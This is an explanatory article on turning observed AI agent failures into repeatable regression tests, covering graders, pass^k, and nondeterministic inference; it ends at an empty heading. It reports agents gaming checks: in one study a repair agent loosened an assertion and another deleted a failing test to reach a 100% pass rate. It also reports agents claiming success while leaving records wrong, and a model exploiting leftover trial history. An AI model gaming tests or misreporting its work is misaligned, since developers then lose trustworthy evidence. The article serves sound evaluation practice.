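# Turning discovered AI agent failures into regression tests and development feedback

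## What an agent regression test is

An agent regression test is a repeatable check that developers run after a change to see whether an AI agent still does something it used to do correctly. Many of these tests start with a failure, such as an agent refunding the wrong amount or deleting the wrong file. A developer recreates the situation as a test case and keeps using it after the fix to catch the failure if it returns. Software engineers have worked this way for decades, but it is harder with agents because an agent can respond differently to the same request from one run to the next.

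### Regression tests in ordinary software

An automated test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on how Google tests its software, Bender gives a minimal example that has a calculator subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. A computer can run a test like this after every change, thousands of times a day, and nobody has to look at it until it fails.

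A regression occurs when a change to a program breaks a feature that used to work. The broken feature may be in a different part of the program from the change, so testing only the new work can miss it. For this reason, *SWE-191*, the entry on regression testing in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to plan and carry out re-testing. It warns that "fixed" code often brings errors of its own, and advises teams to keep the tests that reproduce a defect and rerun them later so that the defect does not recur. The developers of SQLite, a widely deployed database engine, are stricter. They don't consider a bug fixed until the test suite contains new test cases that would exhibit it, and they have added thousands of such tests over the years.

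Google's experience gives some idea of how much tests can help. At one point around 2005, more than 80% of releases of the server behind Google Search contained bugs that affected users and forced engineers to undo the release. The team's technical lead then required tests with every code change. Within a year, the number of emergency releases had halved, although the team was making more changes than ever. This is a company's account of one team, with no comparison group, but the drop is large.

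Bender says Google most wants its test suites to be fast and deterministic. A deterministic test always gives the same result for the same code and input. Tests that lack this property are flaky, which means they pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has changed anything. Engineers who chase too many false alarms stop trusting the suite and start working around it.

### An agent, and an invented example

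An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, together with the code that runs it. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database lookup or a payment. The code, prompts and tool definitions around the model form the scaffold, which many developers call the agent harness. The scaffold sends the request to the model, runs the tool calls the model writes, returns the results and repeats this until the model stops.

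In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent for customer support. The agent has one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. A customer who ordered a $60 jacket and a $25 scarf asks to return the scarf. The shop's developers run this request 20 times. In 17 runs, the agent looks up the order, refunds $25 and tells the customer that her refund for the scarf is on its way. In the other 3, it looks up the order but passes the order total to the refund tool, so it refunds $85 and sends the customer the same message.

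Each of the 20 runs is a trial, one attempt by the agent at one test case. The full record of a trial, with its messages, tool calls, results and decisions, is its trajectory, also called a trace or transcript. A grader, which can be code, a second language model or a person, decides whether the trial passed. The evaluation harness is the infrastructure that starts the trials, records them and applies the graders. It is separate from the agent harness.

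The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, as opposed to what the agent says it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the refund example, a grader that reads only the final message would pass all 20 trials, while one that checks the shop's payment records for exactly one $25 refund for this order would pass 17.

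Researchers now build benchmarks around this second sort of grader. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should be in. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Its checks also fail an agent that makes the right change and an extra, unwanted one. Across the 14 models tested, an average of 10.3% of failed trials were like the three bad refunds, in that the tool call went through but left the records in the wrong state, sometimes while the agent reported success. The share was 27.8% for OpenAI's older o3-pro and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, so better models make this mistake less often. Most of the stronger models' failures began with a tool error or a failed lookup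 from which the agent did not recover.

### What can regress

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a proposed framework for agent regression tests, defines an agent by four components: its prompt, its tools, its language model (with version and sampling settings) and the logic that connects its steps. A change to any of them can make the agent worse, and developers do not control all of them. Bhardwaj gives a hypothetical example of a team whose agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the model's provider has updated the model without notice.

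Changes to an agent's scaffold can also lower its quality, even when people blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined successive versions of Qwen Code CLI, a command-line coding agent, and found substantial drops in quality that had reached production releases. The project's public automated tests could not have caught these drops. They checked that the software's functions worked, but did not measure how many tasks each version solved or how many tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it used. The study suggests that the project lacked such tests because running the agent so often would be expensive, and it does not treat their absence as the only cause of the drops.

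This is why evaluators usually treat the model and the scaffold as one unit. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) count each pairing of a model with a scaffold as a separate agent, and Anthropic's guide also uses "an agent" to mean the two working together. If a refund test passes with one scaffold, developers still have to rerun it when they change the scaffold.

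### Two assumptions that agents break

The calculator test depends on the assumptions that the same input gives the same output and that one run is enough to decide whether the test passes. Bhardwaj points out that agents violate both.

The first assumption fails because of the model's own computation, tools that read changing data, and small differences that build up over many steps (Chawla and Koul, 2026, *Chronicle*). Even if identical output were possible, a test shouldn't require it, because the refund agent can word its reply in many ways, or check the order twice before it pays, and still do the job. A test therefore has to check for a property that every acceptable run shares, such as a single refund of $25 in the payment records.

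Bjarnason and colleagues measured how badly the second assumption fails. They ran each pairing of three models and two scaffolds ten times at each of two settings on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The same agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs they looked at. For example, Qwen3-32B on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 21.4% of the issues in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. The spread remained when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero.

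Those are averages over 500 tasks, where much of the luck cancels out, but a single run of one test case has no such averaging. Suppose a developer at the shop sees one of the $85 refunds, edits a line of the prompt unrelated to refunds, and runs the request again. If the agent's true pass rate is 17 in 20, the new run has an 85% chance of passing, and the useless edit will then look like a fix. It is just as easy to mistake bad luck for a regression when a test that normally passes 98% of the time fails once.

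A deterministic program has regressed if its new version gives a different result from the old one where it should not. For agents, Bhardwaj compares pass rates instead. An agent has regressed if p_new < p_base − δ, where p_base and p_new are the pass rates of the old and new versions, and δ is the smallest drop that the developers care about. Developers can only estimate these rates from repeated trials, so Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where there are too few trials to tell.

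Flakiness in an agent regression test can reflect how often the agent itself fails. The refund test fails in 3 runs out of 20 because the agent pays out the wrong amount that often. In ordinary software, engineers usually treat a flaky test as defective and try to get rid of the flakiness, but an engineer who discards the refund test as unreliable loses the evidence of a real fault in the agent.

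### Capability evaluations and regression evaluations

Developers use capability evaluations to measure what an agent can do, and regression evaluations to check whether it still handles what it handled before. Anthropic recommends filling capability evaluations with tasks that the agent struggles with, so that scores start low and leave room to improve. An agent should pass a regression evaluation nearly every time, so a score of 85%, which would be fine on a hard capability evaluation, is cause for alarm.

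Some teams keep regression tests separate from quality benchmarks. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, has a suite for each. This makes sense because a few newly broken tasks would be hard to see in a combined average that already moves by several points from run to run.

Test cases can move from the capability suite to the regression suite. Once developers have improved an agent enough that it passes every task in a capability evaluation, the evaluation can no longer show whether a new version is better, but it can still show whether it is worse. Anthropic describes such evaluations as "graduating" into the regression suite, where developers run them continuously. They then measure whether the agent can do the tasks reliably, rather than whether it can do them at all.

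A test that comes from an incident usually becomes a regression test more directly. The refund test came from a failure in something the shop already relied on, and its 85% pass rate fits neither description. It becomes a proper regression test once a fix brings that rate close to 100%.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe how an agent performs over repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a program can write several solutions and unit tests can identify one that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k trials succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent needs to succeed consistently.

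If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a single trial, pass@k and pass^k are equal, but they diverge quickly as the number of trials grows. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass^3 of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while its pass@3 is about 98%. The refund agent, at 85%, has a pass@3 of 99.7%, which almost hides the problem. Its pass^10 is about 20%, so if ten customers send this kind of request, the chance that at least one of them gets the wrong amount is about 80%. A shop cannot pick the best of three refunds after the money has gone out, so pass^k is the more useful measure here.

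In practice p is unknown, and developers have n trials of which c succeeded. Yao and colleagues give unbiased estimates for a single task, writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For the refund test, with 17 successes in 20 trials, the estimate of pass^3 is 680/1140, or 59.6%. Cubing the observed 85% gives 61.4%, but this shortcut slightly overestimates pass^3 on average. The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, so one trial must not affect another. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

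For a whole suite, developers compute the measure for each task and then average the results, which can give a very different figure from applying the measure to the average pass rate. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average pass rate, 66.50%, and passed all 20 trials on 47.53% of the tasks. If it had had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would have passed all 20 trials on far fewer than 1% of them. So the model is dependable on nearly half of the tasks and succeeds only about 36% of the time on the rest. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on about 78% of them. Developers using such a model should expect most of the failures they investigate to be intermittent, like the wrong refund.

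### From a failure to a test and back

The work usually runs in a loop. It starts when someone notices a failure, perhaps an $85 refund for a $25 scarf. The developers try to reproduce it by running the request many times in a copy of the shop's systems, and it occurs in 3 of 20 runs. They write a test consisting of the starting database, the customer's message and a grader that reads the payment records. Then they change the system, for instance by having the refund tool take an item number and calculate the amount itself. They rerun the test enough times to judge whether the failure is gone. If the true failure rate is 15%, 20 clean runs in a row would still happen about 4% of the time with no fix. Once satisfied, they keep the test and run it after later changes to the prompt, the tools, the scaffold or the model. They also look for related failures. If the agent also cancels whole orders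 when customers want to cancel one item, the two failures may share a cause, and a single change might fix both.

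## Turning an observed failure into a test case

A bug report describes one run that went wrong. Turning it into a test case requires putting the agent in the same situation again and automatically separating good results from bad ones. The hard parts are working out what the agent should have done and making sure the test fails only when the agent doesn't do it.

### Finding failures to test

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures rather than wait for hundreds. Early in an agent's development, a change often has a large effect, so a small set is enough to show it. A mature agent may need a larger and harder set. Teams whose agents already have users can take failures from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with those that affect users most.

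Zapier, which sells automation software, looks for agent failures in a product that lets non-technical customers build their own agents. Wilinski and Balocco (2025) report in *Turning Fails into Features* that few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Zapier got more responses by asking users, just after the agent finished, whether the run had done what they expected. The team also looks for indirect signs. A customer who tests an agent and then switches it on is probably satisfied, while one who rewords the same request or swears at the agent probably isn't. A language model groups these frustrations for a weekly report, although the team had to do a lot of tinkering before the model could identify what counted as frustration in their product. Wilinski and Balocco also suggest reading the last interactions of customers who left in the past week.

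Customers probably wouldn't report the refund failure, because someone who receives $60 too much has little reason to complain. The shop is more likely to notice when its refunds don't match the returned goods. Its developers then need a way to trace a payment record to the trajectory that produced it.

Wilinski and Balocco say that turning an interesting run into an evaluation should ideally take one click. They recommend recording tool calls, tool errors and the processing steps around the model in the format the running system uses, so that the recorded inputs can go straight into a test case. Recorded tool responses can replace real calls that would, for example, email a customer twice. They also fill in the expected output from the recording, which is safe only if the run was good. In the refund case, the recorded amount is $85. Their talk shows that a team can work this way, but it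 gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much agents improve as a result.

### Confirming the failure and saving its starting state

Before writing a test, a developer should read the trajectory and decide whether the agent was wrong. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where the grader counted Claude Opus 4.5's result as a failure even though the agent was arguably not wrong. It had found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

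The developer has to rule out innocent explanations for the refund, such as a later message in which the customer returned the jacket as well. The trajectory shows that she asked only about the scarf, and the shop refunds only the items that come back, so the agent was wrong.

The developer then saves the starting state. The test needs the order as it stood before the agent acted, because the live database already shows an $85 refund. The developer also records the sampling settings and the versions of the prompt, tool definitions, scaffold code and model, so that others can run the test on the system that failed.

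For a coding agent, a single saved version of the code can provide most of the starting state. Anthropic's training material for developers shows a test file with a field that names the last version before the original change, and every trial starts from that version. A shop with a database and outside payment services has to save more, including recorded tool responses or a rebuilt copy of the environment.

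### From symptom to cause

The $85 refund is a symptom, and one mistake can cause several. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a planning error that leads to four visible defects. Jarmak looks for the first upstream failure, then asks whether the defects would have appeared if that step had gone differently (a counterfactual test). A person should make the final judgement about causes.

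A precise description of the suspected cause makes it easier to test. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026), a system for diagnosing agent failures, records four things: the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it happens, the condition that triggers it, and the correction. In the refund example, the wrong action is passing the order total to the refund tool, which happens between the order lookup and the refund. The trigger is that the customer returns only some of the items in an order, and the correction is to pass the price of the returned items.

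Even a precise explanation may not hold beyond the run it came from. Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations by building new tasks that kept the supposed trigger but changed details such as the subject or the file format, then running the same agent on them. For 48 explanations (40%), the error recurred in none of the new tasks. For only 20 (17%), it recurred in at least two thirds of them. For the rest, it recurred less often or there were fewer than three new tasks. An error that doesn't recur may still have been real and depended on some detail of the original task, but developers should treat a diagnosis from one trajectory as a guess. The refund test can avoid relying on that guess by checking the amount paid, which is wrong whatever the cause.

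Knowing the likely trigger also helps the developer cut the case down. The original conversation may include questions about delivery times, and the database may hold thousands of other orders. Removing them makes the test faster and easier to understand, but the developer may accidentally remove the trigger too. If the developer simplifies the order to a single scarf, the order total and the scarf's price are both $25. The agent will then pass the test every time, even if it still uses the order total instead of the scarf's price.

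The developer therefore has to rerun the test after each cut and check that the failure still occurs. A few runs are not enough, because five runs in a row would pass by chance 44% of the time.

### Stating the task and writing the grader

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working independently, would agree on whether an attempt passed and could pass the task themselves. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that an agent could write a required script correctly and still fail if the instructions didn't specify where to save it and the tests checked only one location.

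The refund task could have a similar problem. Suppose the customer got 10% off for buying the jacket and scarf together. One expert might refund $25 and another $22.50. The shop has to set a policy on which is right, and the agent needs access to it. The customer's message can stay as vague as she wrote it, because the agent will get vague messages in real use. But the test needs a clear right response, even if that is to ask her a question.

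Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, and checking what the agent produced instead of the path it took. The refund grader reads the payment records and passes a trial if they contain exactly one refund for this order, of $25. A more general check could miss the failure. For example, the illustrative graders for a customer-service refund in Anthropic's guide check, among other things, that the refund went through and was no more than $100. An $85 refund for a $25 scarf would meet both conditions.

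Anthropic's training material gives another example of a failure that a general check misses. A coding agent adds logging to an insurer's claims system, and the new code logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. A general privacy script passes the code because it looks for fields tagged "personal information", and this field has no tag. A second check, written for this task, runs the code on a made-up claim and finds the phone number in the log.

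A grader can also be too narrow. At Zapier, models the team considered stronger scored worse on its internal tests. Many of those tests checked a single decision, such as which tool the agent called next. The team had taken the right answers from runs of its existing model, so a new model that reached the goal by another valid route failed. Wilinski and Balocco still use single-step tests to reproduce and fix specific failures, but they prefer tests of the whole run for comparing models. Some of their criteria are specific to one case, such as whether the agent retried after an unexpected calendar error.

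### Checking the test itself

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, which is a known working answer that passes all the graders. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer. Huang and colleagues add a second condition, that doing nothing must fail. If g is the grader, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, π* is the reference solution and "nop" is an agent that takes no action, then a test has to satisfy:

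g(π*) = 1 and g(nop) = 0

These two checks catch only some bad tests. ProbeAgent uses language models to build its tests, and over 1,451 rounds of building, the two checks rejected 349 candidates. A separate model that reviewed the instructions and grader then rejected another 638. The most common problem, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. In 323 rounds the grader did not check the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed a requirement that the instructions never mentioned. Neither the reference solution nor an idle agent attempts a shortcut, so developers should also try the grader on some deliberately bad attempts, as well as on a good one that takes an unusual route. For the refund test, these could be:

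| Attempt | Refunds in the payment records | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | $25 | Pass |
| Agent does nothing | None | Fail |
| Original mistake | $85 | Fail |
| Correct refund and an extra one | $25 and $60 | Fail |
| Agent looks up the order twice, then refunds | $25 | Pass |

A grader that only looked for a $25 refund would wrongly pass the fourth attempt.

The developer also has to check that the test fails on the old system. Because the wrong refund is intermittent, this takes repeated trials, and 20 will usually include at least one failure. If all 20 pass, the developer may have been unlucky or may have removed the trigger, and should run more trials. Twenty failures would also be suspicious, since the original agent usually succeeded. Anthropic says that when a frontier model never passes a task over many trials, the task is usually broken.

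The scarf test needs a second test alongside it to catch overcorrection. In this one, the customer returns both items and the correct refund is $85. Without it, the developers could forbid the agent from ever refunding a whole order, and the scarf test would still pass. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. When its engineers worked on web search for Claude, they wrote some questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

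The developer can then commit the test, saving it alongside the agent's code so that it runs after later changes. In Anthropic's training material, the team that owned the incident writes the test. The material also suggests tracking how long a production incident takes to become a permanent test.

### Two benchmarks with faulty graders

Experienced evaluators also get these steps wrong. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to fixed grading bugs and a less constrained scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, separates the two effects. Replacing the developers' scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting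 the grading raised it to 95%. However, the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the original scaffold than with Claude Code.

The grading errors affected nine tasks. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader rejected answers with small rounding differences. In Anthropic's example, it rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The developers re-marked eight tasks as correct and removed the ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online.

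The developers checked every paper by hand when they built the benchmark, but the best agents then scored only about 20%, so few attempts were good enough to expose the benchmark's faults. As agents improved, they began to solve tasks in correct ways that the developers had not anticipated. A regression test can go wrong in the same way after a team upgrades its model, so a new failure may come from a fault in the test.

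A faulty grader can also favour the wrong agents. Anthropic reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found several such tasks in its benchmark for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. The instructions asked the agent to optimise something until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that stopped at the stated score failed and models that ignored it did better. A regression test like this could lead a development team to train or prompt its agent to disregard instructions.

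### Reproducing bugs automatically

Building an earlier benchmark of 43 reproducible bugs in agent scaffolds by hand took 150 hours, or about three and a half hours per bug. *AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this work, using only public GitHub bug reports that have a published fix.

The system first finds agent projects and picks out the reports that concern the scaffold, such as errors in tool calls or memory. It then builds an isolated environment where the project can run. Finally, a language model writes a test and revises it until the test fails on the version before the fix, in the way the user reported, and passes on the version after. The test may replace the agent's language model or the network with a stand-in, but it has to run the actual faulty code.

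Cheng and colleagues tried this on 225 reports. The system reproduced 20% to 28% of the bugs, depending on which model ran it, compared with 14% for the best existing tool for general software. Each report cost $0.56 to $2.44 on average, or roughly $3 to $9 per reproduced bug when failed attempts are included. In a manual check, 74 of the 75 different bugs it reproduced were valid. In 83% of the unsuccessful runs, the only problem was the environment, such as packages that would not install or a full disk, so writing the test was usually not the obstacle.

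This method would not reproduce the refund failure, because the model chooses the wrong amount and replacing it with a stand-in would remove the fault. The method also needs a finished fix to compare against, which a team with a new incident doesn't have. It suits the part of an agent that is ordinary software. For example, if the shop changes its refund tool to calculate the amount from an item number, a conventional test can check that calculation every time without calling a model.

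A patch can also pass the resulting test without properly fixing the fault. Cheng and colleagues collected 200 reproduced bugs and asked coding agents to fix them. The most successful agent produced patches that passed the tests for 39 bugs, but the researchers judged only 18 correct after comparing them with the developers' own fixes. The agents used GPT-4.1-mini, an old and small model, so current agents would probably fix more.

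### When models write or repair the tests

A model that writes a test from existing code can mistake a fault for the intended behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past code changes from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the existing tests missed. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a regression test for each faulty version without showing it the correct one.

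Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The rest either passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the planted fault made a function raise an error when the user left out an optional setting. The model wrote a test that required the error, so fixing the function would have made the test fail.

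Part of the reason is that test-writing tools usually accept a test only if it passes on the current code, so they discard or rewrite any test that would have revealed a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept some failing tests to count them, so a normal tool would reveal even fewer faults. They also followed the tests that enforced a fault through later changes to the libraries, and 83% to 91% still enforced it at the end.

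The faults were artificial and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the percentages may not carry over to real bugs or stronger models. A stronger model might notice more faults, but that would not help much if the tool kept discarding failing tests. The researchers advise checking each expected value against the specification or the description of the change, not against what the code does now. For an agent, this means working out the expected $25 from the scarf's price and the shop's policy. A model given only the bad trajectory could easily write a test that expects $85.

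Models can also damage good tests when they try to repair them. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) studied a system of agents that wrote, ran and repaired user interface tests for a business application. Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports covering ten groups of tests. Seven of the ten groups ended with all their remaining tests passing.

In one of those seven, an agent replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a check that accepts any non-zero number. In another, an agent deleted a test after repeatedly failing to fix it, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. If these two groups are not counted as successes, the success rate is 50%. The rates are rough because they come from one system and ten groups, but the two incidents show what can happen when an agent's only goal is a passing result. The equivalent change to the refund test would be to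 check only that a refund exists, which would let the $85 refund through.

Lee concludes that a person should approve any change that alters what a test checks or reduces the number of tests. A simple script can flag many of these changes. For example, the test file in Anthropic's training material fails a coding agent that removes any line from the existing tests. This catches weakened checks as well as deleted ones, because version control, the software that tracks changes to code, treats an edited line as a removal and an addition. It also flags legitimate edits, which a person can approve. Before the run, the evaluation harness in the same example copies the checks for grading and deletes the originals from the agent's working folder, so that the agent doesn't come across them while it works.

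## Why a failed run rarely repeats

When the shop's developers rerun the request that led to an $85 refund, the agent will usually refund $25, even if they change nothing. Some of this variation comes from the model and the servers that run it. The rest comes from the tools, data and timing around the model, which developers can mostly control.

### Token sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If y_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is:

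p_i = e^(y_i / T) / Σ_j e^(y_j / T)

Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, the server picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

Developers can choose the temperature only if the provider lets them. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 has no such setting. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which describes a tool that looks for the step that caused a failure, warns that other frontier models may not accept one either.

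Lowering the temperature also changes the agent under test. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview, on one scaffold, solved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at zero as at its usual setting. A team that runs its product at temperature 1 and its regression tests at zero may be testing a noticeably different agent from the one its customers use.

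### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, running each set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). Accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on half of the college mathematics questions, but its ten responses to a question were never all word-for-word identical.

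Those models are old, but newer ones also give different outputs for the same prompt. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a small test that sent each prompt ten times at temperature zero. The outputs were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. The exact sum is 1.012. If the computer adds from left to right, it loses every small number:

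1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the same happens twice more. The result is 1.00.

If it adds the numbers in pairs, two of the small ones combine before they meet the large one:

(1.00 + 0.004) + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so the example is fairly realistic.

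The order of addition changes because servers process requests from several users together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a sum of four numbers. With only one request, parts of the graphics processor would be idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them and then combines the halves, as in the second calculation above. With four requests, there is enough work to keep the parts busy, so each computes whole sums from left to right, as in the first calculation. One user's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the server.

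A server running a language model would repeat its output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a developer who shares the server cannot control what other users send. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the random order in which parallel hardware finishes its work is not the main problem, though people often blame it. The lab's engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

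The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

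### Deterministic inference and its cost

Engineers can make inference (running a trained model) deterministic by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. Deterministic inference is slower because the software can no longer pick the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds in the deterministic version, and 42 seconds after later improvements to that version.

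Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown can also affect other users' requests. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, and making one of them deterministic cut the output of the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

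Newer methods are faster. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recheck recent tokens in fixed-size groups, and go back if the tokens don't match. They recheck only the requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch to the same size with dummy tokens. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. It works best with many simultaneous requests, so it would suit a large test suite better than a single conversation.

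The deterministic modes also don't always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes, comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying how the server scheduled and cached its work. Three configurations matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches on Gemma 3 4B. Many such mismatches would not change the text. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

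Deterministic inference is therefore an option mainly for teams that run their own models. It also works at temperatures above zero. SGLang lets a developer set a seed for each request, so the same prompt and seed produce the same draws. If the shop hosted its own model, it could run the refund test with seeds 1 to 20, find the three that lead to $85, and repeat those runs as often as it liked.

This would help the developers study the failure, but it wouldn't prove that they had fixed it. Once they edit the prompt, the model computes different probabilities, and seed 7 might lead to a correct refund by luck. Later customers will also word their requests differently, so the agent could still get some of them wrong.

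### How one token changes a whole run

A model chooses each token based on everything it has written so far, so one difference tends to produce more. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. In most of the cases they plotted, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then had almost no matching stretch after it.

In an agent, the text the model generates also determines which tool it calls, and the result of that call determines what the model reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task usually diverge very early. For DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, the median first differing token was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, in trajectories that are typically many times longer.

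In one reported example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task in the web framework Django, both at temperature zero, were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent guessed which file to look in, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The difference in wording may not have decided the outcome by itself, since either run could have gone wrong or recovered at many later points.

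*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked at tool calls instead of tokens. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, giving 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Agents were less consistent when the request was vague. In 60% of the pairs that differed, the first difference came in the first two steps, partly because most tasks needed only two or three calls.

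Tasks on which an agent kept to a similar sequence of tools had a success rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the rest. Differences in arguments did not predict failure, because many were harmless, such as a name with or without a capital letter. These findings would be a bad guide for the shop, because its agent calls the same two tools in the same order in all 20 runs, and the only important difference is the amount it passes to the refund tool.

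### Changes made by the model provider

Besides updating a model without notice, a provider can keep the same model and change the software and hardware that run it. The software changes quickly. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) counts 1,918 code changes merged into vLLM in June 2026, though many would not affect a given model's output.

Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which varied the graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across them was 9 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems, where each answer is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems it was 1 point, but more than 90% of the answers still differed in at least one place between configurations. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers cut this share to 2.2% but roughly doubled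 the memory and time needed.

Developers can ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one, but they usually can't choose the provider's hardware or find out when it changes. Comparing a new agent's results with last month's is therefore risky. If developers run the old and new versions of the agent over the same period, they are less likely to mistake a change at the provider for the effect of their own work.

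### Changes in the agent's surroundings

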